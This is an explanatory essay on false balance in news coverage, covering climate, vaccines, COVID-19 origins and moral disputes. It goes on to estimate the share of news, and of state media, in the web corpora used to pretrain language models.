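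Some newsrooms pay outside firms to assess their balance. CJR reported in December 2025 that the Associated Press, *Newsweek* and the owner of *Politico* are clients of AllSides, a company that rates news outlets as left, right or centre. AllSides audits newsrooms for bias and gives a trademarked certificate to those that pass. Joan Donovan, who teaches journalism at Boston University, compares such firms to referees in a game with very few rules. A certificate of balance is also weak evidence of accuracy, which is what Lippmann cared about.

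USAFacts, which former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer funds with $30 million a year, is about as neutral as a publisher can be. Its staff work from government data, interview nobody and use as few adjectives as they can, because Ballmer considers adjectives partisan. When the National Guard was patrolling American cities, USAFacts published explanations of what the Guard is and how many people serve in it. Neither party could object to these explanations, but they didn't tell residents what the soldiers were doing in their streets.

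## When giving both sides misleads readers

False balance means presenting the sides of a dispute as comparable when the evidence or agreement behind them is very unequal. A story can be falsely balanced even if every sentence in it is true. The reporter can quote everyone accurately and give each a fair share of the space, and readers may still misunderstand where the dispute stands.

How to recognise false balance depends on the kind of question. Suppose the housing minister says that most beds at the Millbrook shelter were empty last winter, and a volunteer says they were full. A reporter can settle this by checking the shelter's register, so a story that only prints both claims is falsely balanced. The minister also says that closing shelters pushes people into permanent homes. If eight of ten good studies found no such effect, the evidence is unequal but the question is still open, so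 the other two studies deserve a mention but not half the story. Her critics say that closing shelters is cruel. That is a moral question that can't be settled with records or studies, so it is much less clear when treating both sides equally would be false balance.

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) starts from a similar distinction by the journalist Ross Gelbspan. He thought that giving both sides equal weight was a fundamental check on bias in political and social disputes, but that it misled readers about science, where one view often has far more evidence behind it. Reporters still give both sides equal weight, partly because they can't check the claims themselves, as in Tuchman's example of the senator's claim about missiles. Boykoff and Boykoff cite two communication researchers who call balance "a surrogate for validity checks".

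### Counting both sides in climate news

Boykoff and Boykoff studied how often this happened in American coverage of climate change. They searched four leading newspapers (*The Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*) for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned "global warming", leaving out editorials, columns and letters. They found 3,543 stories and read 636 of them. In a trial run, they agreed on 93 percent of their codings.

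Of these stories, 340 dealt with whether people were warming the planet. Fifty-three percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained the warming. Another 35 percent mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, the approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The rest divided almost evenly between stories that presented only the human contribution and stories that stressed doubts about it. In 1995 the *Post* quoted a London weather forecaster who expected the theory of man-made warming to be remembered as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

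In 1988 and 1989, most stories stressed the human contribution to global warming. From 1990, balanced stories took over as the issue became political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. If reporters feel obliged to quote a dissenter, anyone who can supply one has a good chance of getting into the news, and industry groups saw this opportunity. A plan that leaked in 1998 proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on the media. It would have measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

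The count makes some of the early stories look more misleading than they were. Boykoff and Boykoff took the consensus from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research. But in its first report, in 1990, the panel said that natural variation could still account for the observed warming, and that scientists would probably need a decade or more to detect a human effect beyond doubt. It first reported a "discernible" human influence in its second report. Presenting both explanations may have been a fair description of an open question in 1991, but it was not in 2001.

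They also coded 367 stories on what to do about global warming. They classed 78 percent as balanced because the stories gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary steps and to urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts the finding on causes, objects that the study confuses scientific findings with judgements about what people ought to do. The objection seems right. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a voluntary scheme would allow, but choosing between that warming and the cost of preventing it also requires a judgement about who should bear which losses, and scientists have no special authority on that.

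Later counts found much less balance on the causes of climate change. In *Flogging a dead norm* (2007), Maxwell Boykoff compared American and British newspapers from 2003 to 2006. American coverage diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in the first two years and then moved closer to it, while British coverage never diverged much. According to his figures for 2003, reported in DeSmog's *Clumsy Media Bias Dwindling, but U.S. Still Behind the U.K*, American papers set one side against the other more than 35 percent of the time, and British papers quoted contrarians in 1.67 percent of their stories. Reporters in both countries had the same science to work from, so the difference presumably came from American newsrooms or American politics. Boykoff mentioned the split between the political parties.

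McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, extended the count to 17 newspapers in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States from 2005 to 2019. They drew 4,856 articles at random from about 246,000, and two people coded each one. They discarded articles that took no view on the causes of climate change, which left 2,662. Ninety percent of these presented humans as a significant cause, 6 percent balanced human against natural causes, and 4 percent denied the human contribution or played it down. The share of balanced articles reached about 10 percent in 2010 and 2011, after hackers released climate scientists' emails, and fell to 1 percent in 2015.

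The drop from 53 percent to 6 exaggerates how much reporters changed, because McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, whose writers never had to be balanced, and covered a different set of papers. But *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which are in both studies, balanced only 7 and 4 percent of their articles in the later one. By then, the least accurate papers dismissed the human contribution more often than they gave both sides, and more balance would have made those dismissive articles more accurate. Canada's *National Post* dismissed the human contribution in 20 percent of its articles and balanced 9 percent, and the figures for Britain's *Daily Mail* were almost the same.

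McAllister and colleagues want people to stop making blanket statements about balanced climate coverage, which researchers still support by citing the 2004 study. They also warn that opponents of climate action now argue less about the causes of climate change and more about whether particular policies are worthwhile, and that the consensus on causes is less useful to editors in judging those policy arguments. A model trained on newspaper archives from these decades would have learned from both the balanced stories of the 1990s and the plainer ones that followed.

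### One expert from each side

Content analyses can't show that anybody was misled. To see how a reader might be, suppose that 97 of 100 experts agree about something, and a story quotes one of them and one of the three who disagree. A reader who takes the quotations as a sample of expert opinion has drawn two experts and found them opposed. With a real split of 97 to 3, two experts picked at random would disagree about 6 percent of the time:

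2 × (97/100) × (3/99) ≈ 0.059.

With a split of 50 to 50, they would disagree about half the time:

2 × (50/100) × (50/99) ≈ 0.505.

Opposed quotations are therefore more than eight times as likely if the experts are evenly split. A reader who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 90 percent sure of the even split. Her arithmetic is correct, but the reporter did not pick at random. A reporter who sets out to quote one expert from each side will get opposed quotations whatever the split, so the quotations show only that at least one expert dissents.

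If the reporter then adds that 97 of 100 researchers in the field agree with Dr A, a reader who believes this should expect two randomly chosen experts to agree 94 percent of the time. In principle, the added sentence fully corrects the misleading impression created by giving both sides.

Real readers were exposed to this kind of story for a long time after 1998, when the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). According to the Columbia Journalism Review, specialist reporters mostly kept the claim in proportion at first. *A dangerous balancing act* (2019) recounts how campaigners then took it to writers without scientific training and urged them to report "both sides". Non-specialists wrote over 80 percent of the British MMR stories. In surveys of the British public described in Open University course material,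 the share of people who thought the research was equally divided rose from 39 to 53 percent between April and October of one year during the controversy. This happened even though some reports had included the fact that the great majority of experts considered the vaccine safe.

Surveys like these can't separate the effect of balanced stories from the effect of everything else people heard. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or something unrelated. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for these readers' lower certainty, as one would expect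 if readers treat quotations as a sample of expert opinion. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) reports a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which readers of a balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether quotations from both sides could mislead people who had been told exactly how many experts held each view. In the first three experiments, participants estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Critics had agreed that five were good and were divided on the other five. All participants saw how many critics had given each film positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some also saw excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled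 as such. These participants distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films than those who saw only the counts, even though they had all the information they needed to discount the excerpts.

The effects Koehler reports were small to moderate, with Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within a group) of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The largest came from the experiment in which people first had to rate each excerpt, and therefore had to read it. In that experiment, people who saw only the counts gave the good films an average of 89 out of 100 and the mediocre ones 54, while those who also saw the opposed excerpts gave them 84 and 54. Those who saw the excerpts also thought that critics in general agreed with one another far less, by about one standard deviation.

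The last experiment used real answers from a panel of prominent economists. On whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 93 percent agreed, 5 percent were uncertain and 2 percent disagreed. The 393 participants each judged one of four statements, two with strong agreement and two without. All of them saw the percentages, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments hardly changed how much agreement people perceived where the panel was divided, but clearly reduced it where agreement was strong. This difference in the comments' effect explained only about 3 percent of the variation not explained by the other factors in Koehler's analysis. People who read the comments were also less willing to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

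Koehler suggests several possible explanations, one of which is that people are bad at allowing for how somebody chose the evidence in front of them. In an older experiment he cites, people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalised to other guards, even though they knew he was unusually cruel.

In weight-of-evidence reporting, a journalist quotes both sides and then says where most experts stand. Koehler calls this an "imperfect remedy" in the University of Waterloo article *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, but it does seem to help. Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement, whether or not a consensus view appeared beside them and however expert the contrarian was. A later statement emphasising the consensus reduced the weight people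 gave to the contrarians, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*. These results are compatible with Koehler's, since everyone in his experiments saw the count of experts on each side and he was measuring the distortion that remained.

Inviting more guests from the larger side of a televised debate, to convey the weight of evidence, may not protect viewers from misleading claims. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly students, a mock debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Five advocates of the vaccine against one opponent protected viewers no better than three against three, although about four-fifths of those asked could recall the numbers correctly. A warning beforehand about false balance reduced the damage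 a little. Directly answering the opponent's claims helped considerably more, apparently because viewers wanted to know why he was wrong.

### Due weight at the BBC

British broadcasters, unlike newspapers, have a formal duty to be impartial. Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, impartiality should be "due" and views should get "due weight", so a minority view need not get the same space as the prevailing consensus. In 2010 the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, commissioned the geneticist Steve Jones to review how well this standard worked in science coverage.

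Jones reported in 2011 that the coverage was generally good, but that programmes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions undue attention. His examples included the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and climate change. He made up a debate in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, an activist insists on five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is something like four and a half but the debate goes on. The BBC started workshops on the problem for its journalists. In a 2014 passage that Koehler quotes, the Trust asked journalists to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and make it clear to audiences.

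In August 2017 the BBC radio programme *Today* interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and prominent climate sceptic, who said that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous decade. The presenter did not correct him, and in 2018 the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, ruled that the BBC had broken its accuracy rules. That September Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news, admitted in a briefing to journalists that the BBC got climate change wrong too often. She wrote that they did not need to include outright deniers of climate change to be impartial, just as they would not invite someone to deny the result of last Saturday's football match.

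The same briefing allowed sceptics to debate how fast the climate will change or which policies a government should adopt. This draws the line between the cause of warming and the response to it, roughly as Inkstain proposed. The rule works well for claims like Lawson's, which an editor can check against the temperature record. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide whether a question is settled, and people who are sure of their own side tend to think it is.

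### The origin of COVID-19

The case against balance has had critics from the start. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* accused Boykoff and Boykoff of "making a case for censorship in favor of special interests". The institute had its own stake in the debate because it lobbied against climate regulation. Pielke's *Climate Journalism is Broken* offers a more considered criticism, arguing that Boykoff and Boykoff's 2004 argument succeeded so well that reporters now leave out legitimate disagreement and weak but alarming claims get through unchecked.

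The origin of COVID-19 is a better test of the objection than climate change, because far less evidence was available. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, where a laboratory studied bat coronaviruses. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. One of the statement's organisers led a group that had funded research at the laboratory. That month, *The Washington Post* said in a headline that Senator Tom Cotton, who had raised the possibility of a leak, was repeating a conspiracy theory that experts had already debunked.

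Nobody had debunked the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable, and the *Post* corrected its headline. American intelligence agencies have since disagreed, mostly with low confidence on either side. In a survey published in 2024 by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent and a research accident 21 percent. An advisory group of the World Health Organization said in 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory leak without data China had not shared.

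One reply is that the editors of 2020 misapplied the idea of false balance by treating a question with thin and unequal evidence as settled. Many also failed to distinguish the claim that someone had engineered the virus as a weapon from the much more plausible claim that a natural virus had escaped by accident. Weight-of-evidence reporting would have served readers well. A reporter could have described both possibilities, said that most virologists leaned towards an animal origin, and explained which records were missing. If a story simply quoted one scientist from each side, readers might well conclude that the chances were even, which few experts believed.

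The reply is good but incomplete, because an editor who looked for expert opinion in February 2020 would have found the *Lancet* statement and might reasonably have taken it for the consensus. To avoid that mistake, she would have had to ask what the agreement was based on. Climate scientists had decades of independent measurements by groups that would have gained prestige by proving the others wrong, while the signatories in 2020 had a few weeks of genetic analysis and no access to the laboratory's records. Expert agreement is strong evidence when the experts have had a chance to find out if they are wrong, and an editor can often tell whether they have had that chance without judging the science.

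### What could settle a moral question

Some moral questions have two sides only because someone can be found to defend almost any position. If a newspaper ran a feature on slavery that quoted one historian against it and one enthusiast in favour, most readers would find it grotesque and call the balance false. But an editor can't justify leaving out the enthusiast by citing a temperature record or a literature review, as she could when leaving out someone who denies climate change. She needs another basis for the decision in place of expert consensus, and there are several candidates.

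Expert opinion is the weakest of the reasons to stop quoting one side of a dispute. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 82 percent said that first-trimester abortion is ordinarily permissible. Hardly any editor would stop quoting opponents of abortion because of this, and I doubt that many philosophers would want her to.

Philosophers who disagree about abortion often start from different premises about what a fetus is owed, and no measurement will show that either group is wrong.

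Legal claims are easier to check than moral ones. A reporter can state as fact that a court has ruled a detention unlawful. But a practice can be legal and still wrong, as slavery was under American law until 1865. Governments can also have their lawyers write opinions that justify what they want to do, as the Bush administration did when Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding.

Declarations of rights avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on one government. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. It prohibits slavery and torture without exception, so a reporter who treats either as wrong can point to a standard that nearly every state says it accepts. Much of the world was still under colonial rule and had no vote, though many former colonies later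 wrote similar rights into their constitutions. The declaration is less helpful in particular cases. Article 25 includes housing in the right to an adequate standard of living, which is relevant in Millbrook, but the minister can accept that right and still say that her policy will house more people.

Journalists rely roughly on near-universal agreement when they place a view in Hallin's sphere of consensus, but such agreement has a mixed record as evidence that a moral view is right. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, compared with 94 percent in 2021. An editor in 1958 who gave moral views space in proportion to their support would have treated defenders of such marriages as cranks. Agreement is better evidence when it has survived open argument and the people a practice harms have had a say. The modern consensus against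 slavery meets that test, unlike the 1958 consensus against interracial marriage.

Readers can be misled about a moral dispute even if nobody can prove which side is right, because how many people hold each view is a matter of fact. Koehler's film study suggests this. Whether a film is good is partly a matter of taste, yet two opposed excerpts distorted people's impression of what the critics thought. A story that quotes one supporter and one opponent of a policy that nine in ten people reject could have the same effect. A poll result would help to correct that impression, though it would not show that the majority is right.

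Moral disputes also contain factual claims, which a reporter can weigh as usual. In Millbrook, the reporter can state that every bed was full on 81 nights and that eight of the ten studies found no movement into permanent homes. The minister may say that the money would do more good elsewhere, and the minister's critics may say that nobody should sleep outside in February to save it. The reporter has no record like the register to consult on that question, so quoting both sides is not false balance.

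## How much news the training corpora contain

Researchers use three methods to estimate how much of a language model's training text is news. They match the web addresses in a corpus against a list of news outlets, have a program classify each page by format or topic, or add up the tokens that the developer reports for each source. Estimates for the same corpus can differ widely depending on the method and on whether researchers count pages or tokens.

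A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000 web pages and one million tokens. Sixty pages come from the *Millbrook Gazette*'s website: 30 news reports of 500 tokens each, 10 opinion columns of 1,000 tokens each, and 20 pages of recipes and cinema listings of 250 tokens each. Another 10 news reports from the *Gazette*, also of 500 tokens each, appear on a finance portal that republished them. The remaining pages are blogs, shops and code.

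| What counts as news | Share of pages | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anything on a listed news outlet's site | 6% | 3% |
| Pages that a classifier labels as news reports | 4% | 2% |
| Sources that the developer names as news | 0% | 0% |

Identifying news by matching web addresses to a list of news sites includes the recipes on those sites and misses news reports on portals that aren't listed. A perfect classifier of news reports would find all of them and leave out opinion columns. A developer who lists sources only as "web pages" and "code" gives no figure for news. The share of tokens is usually more informative than the share of pages because models train on tokens, but pages are easier to count. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of several corpora, counts both pages and tokens for each website.

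The zero in the last row is realistic. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the main pretraining mix of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The mix has seven parts, including web pages, academic papers, code and Wikipedia, and none is specifically for news. But the web pages come from a collection called DCLM-Baseline, which does contain news. *FlexOlmo* (2025) explains that the developers of another open model used a classifier to extract news articles from the same collection, to stand in for text that publishers might keep closed.

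### Early counts of C4

The first detailed counts were of C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google made by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot of the web. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents. Google's patent archive contributed the most tokens of any website, and *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera were also among the largest sources. In a sample of pages, 51 percent were hosted in the United States. A server's location is only a rough guide to where the writer lives, but much of the news in C4 presumably came from newsrooms that follow the American objectivity norm.

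The Washington Post (2023) sorted C4's websites by industry. Its reporters began with the 1,000 largest sites, according to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, but found that these held only 8 percent of the tokens. They then got a list of all 15.7 million domains from the Allen Institute and merged mobile and foreign-language versions of the same site. The web analytics firm Similarweb could categorize about two-thirds of the sites. Most of the others had gone offline, and some of those may have been small newspapers.

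News and media came third, behind business with 16 percent and technology with 15 percent. News sites therefore supplied at most 15 percent of the tokens from categorized sites, and their share of the whole corpus is unknown. The categories are rough. The *Post* put Yahoo Finance, which carries a lot of news, under business, and *The Atlantic*, which publishes many essays, under news.

Readers probably remember the ranking of individual sites better. *The New York Times* came fourth, the *Los Angeles Times* sixth, *The Guardian* seventh, *Forbes* eighth and HuffPost ninth, so news outlets took half of the top ten places. The *Post* itself was eleventh. This sounds like dominance, but the corpus is spread so thinly that even a site near the top supplies very little of it. *The Guardian* reportedly accounted for 0.05 percent of C4's tokens:

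0.0005 × 156 billion = 78 million tokens.

At about 1,000 tokens an article, 78 million tokens is 78,000 articles. The percentage is rounded, so the true figure could be between about 70 and 86 million tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) looked up his personal blog in the *Post*'s search tool and found that it had contributed 189,767 tokens, so *The Guardian* had roughly 400 times as much text in C4. A hundred newspapers of *The Guardian*'s size would make up only 5 percent of the corpus. If news had close to the share that its third place suggests, most of it came from much smaller sites.

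### The publishers' figures

Publishers have produced the best-known evidence that developers favour news. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade group with more than 2,200 members, wants AI companies to pay for articles. The News/Media Alliance's *AI White Paper with Technical Analysis* (2023) argues that training on them without permission infringes copyright. For its technical appendix, analysts took 16 publications that members had volunteered and counted their unique web addresses in four datasets. The publications made up

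- 0.02 percent of the addresses in a 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl;
- 0.15 percent of those in C4;
- 1.8 percent of those in OpenWebText;
- 1.97 percent of those in OpenWebText2.

OpenWebText and OpenWebText2 are public imitations of datasets that OpenAI built for its early models. They consist of pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had voted up. The Alliance concludes that curated datasets give publishers between five and almost a hundred times the weight they have in Common Crawl.

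Most of the increase comes from one publication, identified in the appendix only as Publication 4. It supplied 62 percent of the sample's addresses in OpenWebText2, compared with 8 percent in Common Crawl. Two of the 16 publications had a smaller share of OpenWebText2 than of Common Crawl. Reddit users evidently liked some outlets much more than others, so a different set of volunteer publications could have given a very different total.

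The comparison with C4 is also flawed because Common Crawl holds pages in every language and C4 only those in English. Dodge and colleagues counted 1.1 billion English pages in the 2019 snapshot before cleaning. If the 2021 snapshot had about as many, the 16 publications made up 0.05 percent of its English pages. The filters would then have raised their share about threefold, rather than more than sevenfold.

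George Wukoson, the lead AI lawyer at the publisher Ziff Davis, and Joey Fortuna, its chief technology officer, did a similar study of 15 publishers in 2024. Those publishers made up 0.44 percent of Common Crawl and 12.04 percent of OpenWebText2, according to the trade body Digital Content Next. The Alliance had found a share of less than 2 percent in OpenWebText2. Both studies matched web addresses, so the choice of publishers must explain most of the difference. OpenWebText2 also contains outlets on neither list, so neither number is its total share of news.

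Wukoson and Fortuna also scored websites by "domain authority", a measure of prominence that search marketers use. More than half of the domains in Common Crawl scored below 10 out of 100, while 39.4 percent of OpenWebText2 came from domains scoring 90 or more. They read this as a sign that developers prefer high-quality publishers. But a high average score was almost guaranteed, because domain authority depends heavily on how many other sites link to a domain, and OpenWebText2 is a collection of pages that people linked to. Wikipedia and YouTube also have high scores. BuzzStream's *New Data Suggests AI Prefers High DA Publishers* (2025) notes that Ziff Davis owns Moz, the company that devised the measure.

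Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024) reports that Ziff Davis had no major licensing deal at the time and did the study partly to inform its talks with AI firms. The Alliance also had money at stake. Their financial interest does not make the counts wrong, and the rise from Common Crawl to the Reddit-based sets is too large for the flaws to explain. But OpenWebText2 was only one part of a larger collection called the Pile, so the 12 percent figure for its pages can't be taken as the share of any model's training run.

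### How filters change the share of news

Selecting pages by links raises the share of news sites, because people share news, but not necessarily the share of news reports. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) classified the genres in OpenWebText and in ukWac, a plain crawl of British websites. The British crawl had far more advertising and shopping pages. OpenWebText was skewed towards argument, including opinion columns, political blogs and discussion forums, so its link filter may well have brought in more opinion columns than news reports.

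Developers now mostly filter web pages with classifiers that score the text itself, and these have the opposite effect on news reports. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements. The researchers sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned, deduplicated Common Crawl text by topic and separately by format, with 24 categories of each. Llama 3.1, a large language model, labelled about 80,000 pages for the final stage of training a much smaller model, which then classified the rest.

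News articles, defined as journalists' reports on current events, made up 9.0 percent of the corpus, or about 18 billion tokens. Editorials, profiles and long reads were in a separate category, "nonfiction writing", together with essays and memoirs by other professional writers. Press releases, also a separate category, made up 3.4 percent. News articles and nonfiction writing together made up 15.6 percent, so much of the gap between 9 percent and the *Post*'s ceiling of 15 percent could come from whether newspaper columns count as news.

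Wettig and colleagues then applied two widely used quality filters separately and kept about 30 billion of the highest-scoring tokens from each. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value. The DCLM filter gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI chat model. The table shows each category's percentage of the corpus before and after filtering.

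| Category | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Politics (as a topic) | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Both filters reduced the share of news reports and increased the share of nonfiction writing. There was more news than nonfiction writing before filtering, but nearly three times as much nonfiction writing as news after the DCLM filter. This is probably because a report on a council vote contains little textbook material and doesn't read like a chatbot's explanation. With the DCLM filter, the style of an existing chat model also affects which human writing a new base model learns from.

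The last row shows why the choice between topic and format matters. The DCLM filter increased the share of text about politics by more than half while removing more than half of the news reports. A researcher who used political text as a stand-in for news would conclude that the filter favours news.

These percentages depend on the classifier. Where Llama had high confidence in a page's format, the smaller model gave the same label 92 percent of the time, and Llama's label changed in about 3 percent of such cases when the researchers reordered the options. The difference between 9.0 and 3.9 is much too large for these inconsistencies to explain. But the researchers defined news and a model labeled the pages, so a journalist might draw the boundaries differently.

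Developers who adjust the mix to raise test scores may reduce news further. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures to predict which mixture would score best on two standard tests, one covering many school and university subjects and one of common sense. The mixture predicted to be best contained 3.1 percent news articles. It had nearly six times the original share of tutorials and more than six times the original share of academic writing.

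OLMo 2 used the DCLM filter for its web pages, so around 4 percent of them may be news reports. The share is harder to check for the Allen Institute's newer models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers divided Dolma 3, a pool of 8 trillion tokens, into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, but they did not classify it by format. The politics section would mix news with essays, campaign pages and forum arguments. The quality classifier was trained partly on chatbot conversations, as DCLM's was, so it would tend to give news lower scores.

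Even a small percentage of such a pool is a lot of text. If 4 percent of 8 trillion tokens were news, that would be 320 billion tokens, more than 4,000 times what *The Guardian* contributed to C4.

The share is higher in some other languages. *CLASSLA-web* (2024) used a genre classifier on seven collections of South Slavic web pages. News made up 28 percent of the Slovenian texts and about two-thirds of those from the Bosnian, Montenegrin and Macedonian webs. The share tended to be larger in poorer countries (its correlation with income per person was −0.90), probably because richer countries have more companies advertising online. These figures can't be compared directly with the English 9 percent, because they count texts rather than tokens and the classifier used different categories from Wettig's. In a later crawl, described in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*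 (2026), news was still the largest genre in every collection. Sport was the most common news topic in most of them, so a good deal of news text involves no moral question.

### State media in FineWeb

FineWeb is an open corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens of English web text, with a companion, FineWeb-2, for other languages. Both are cleaned versions of Common Crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) contains the most thorough count of state media in the two corpora. State media here means outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets under government control, such as Russia's RT.

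Li and colleagues matched page addresses in FineWeb against 1,183 web addresses of state outlets and found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. The total includes repeats, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Without repeats, the total is 58 million. They took each outlet's degree of government control from a database called State Media Monitor.

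State media made up 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013, about 0.6 percent in early 2017 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Over the whole period, the share of these pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 percent. It is easy to read this as a flood of propaganda, but multiplying the percentages gives a different picture. As a share of all English pages,

- controlled outlets went from 0.39 × 0.36 ≈ 0.14 percent to 0.93 × 0.19 ≈ 0.18 percent;
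- independent outlets went from 0.61 × 0.36 ≈ 0.22 percent to 0.07 × 0.19 ≈ 0.01 percent.

Controlled outlets gained a little, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues trace the change to two abrupt shifts. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From late 2024 independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, a drop Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers.

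The study applies the database's 2025 ratings to every year, although governments tighten or loosen their control over time. This matters most for the United States, which has more English state-media pages than any other country. State Media Monitor moved the agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled in 2025, so even its pages from 2013 count as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent. That change is smaller than with the 2025 ratings, but the conclusion is the same. The list of addresses is also current, so it may miss older pages from outlets that have since changed domains.

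These are all shares of web pages in general. Li and colleagues say that news would be a better denominator, but they did not calculate that share. If about 9 percent of FineWeb were news, as in Wettig's corpus, state media would have been roughly 2 percent of the news in 2025. This estimate indicates only the rough scale, because it divides a share of pages by a share of tokens from another corpus.

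In languages with little web text, state media can be a major source. They supply 17.8 percent of all pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. Controlled outlets account for nearly 60 percent of the Uyghur and Belarusian state-media pages. State media also supply 7.7 percent of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of those pages come from independent outlets. Russian has millions of state-media pages, but they make up only 1.0 percent of the total because there is so much other Russian text. In Chinese the share is 0.2 percent.

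### Publishers leave Common Crawl

*The New York Times* and some other publishers had shut out Common Crawl for years, according to the Mozilla Foundation. In April 2026, 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*, opted out together, Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports. According to its *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the News/Media Alliance demanded on their behalf that Common Crawl delete articles when publishers ask, forbid the use of its archive for AI, and tell users how to contact publishers for a licence. Danish and French press organisations had already asked Common Crawl to remove their members' articles.

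Opting out mainly affects future corpora. Deleting an article from Common Crawl does not delete it from C4, FineWeb or any copy that a company has already downloaded. Wukoson and Fortuna found evidence that old public datasets still influence newer models.

Famous outlets also contribute less text than their prominence suggests. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a study of what models lose when developers respect opt-outs, lists ten large news sites that a developer would have to drop, including the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Together, the ten sites held about one billion tokens, compared with ten billion for nine medical sites. Losing the news sites would probably change the kind of news in a corpus more than the amount. It would probably also change the political balance of that news if outlets on one side are more likely to opt out.

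News text is also plentiful overall. Common Crawl runs a separate news archive, and *Infini-News* (2026) makes about 1.36 billion of its articles searchable, from more than 100,000 registered domains. The articles run from August 2016 to April 2026, and the monthly count peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many publishers began blocking crawlers after that, which may have reduced the count, though technical changes in the crawl could also have done so. A developer who wanted a model to learn mainly from journalism could get hundreds of billions of tokens from this archive.

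Developers can also buy access to news articles. But Axios reported that by November 2024 most news companies making deals had shifted their focus away from training, because training deals tended to bring in money only once, and toward longer contracts under which a chatbot looks up current articles to answer questions. Text that a model looks up can sway its answer, as Li and colleagues found with state media, but it isn't part of the pretraining corpus. So the announcement of a deal doesn't show that a model trained on more news.

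The developers of closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish how much news they collect, how much of it remains after filtering, or how heavily they weight it in training. The Alliance's white paper acknowledges that its counts don't show what any commercial model was trained on.

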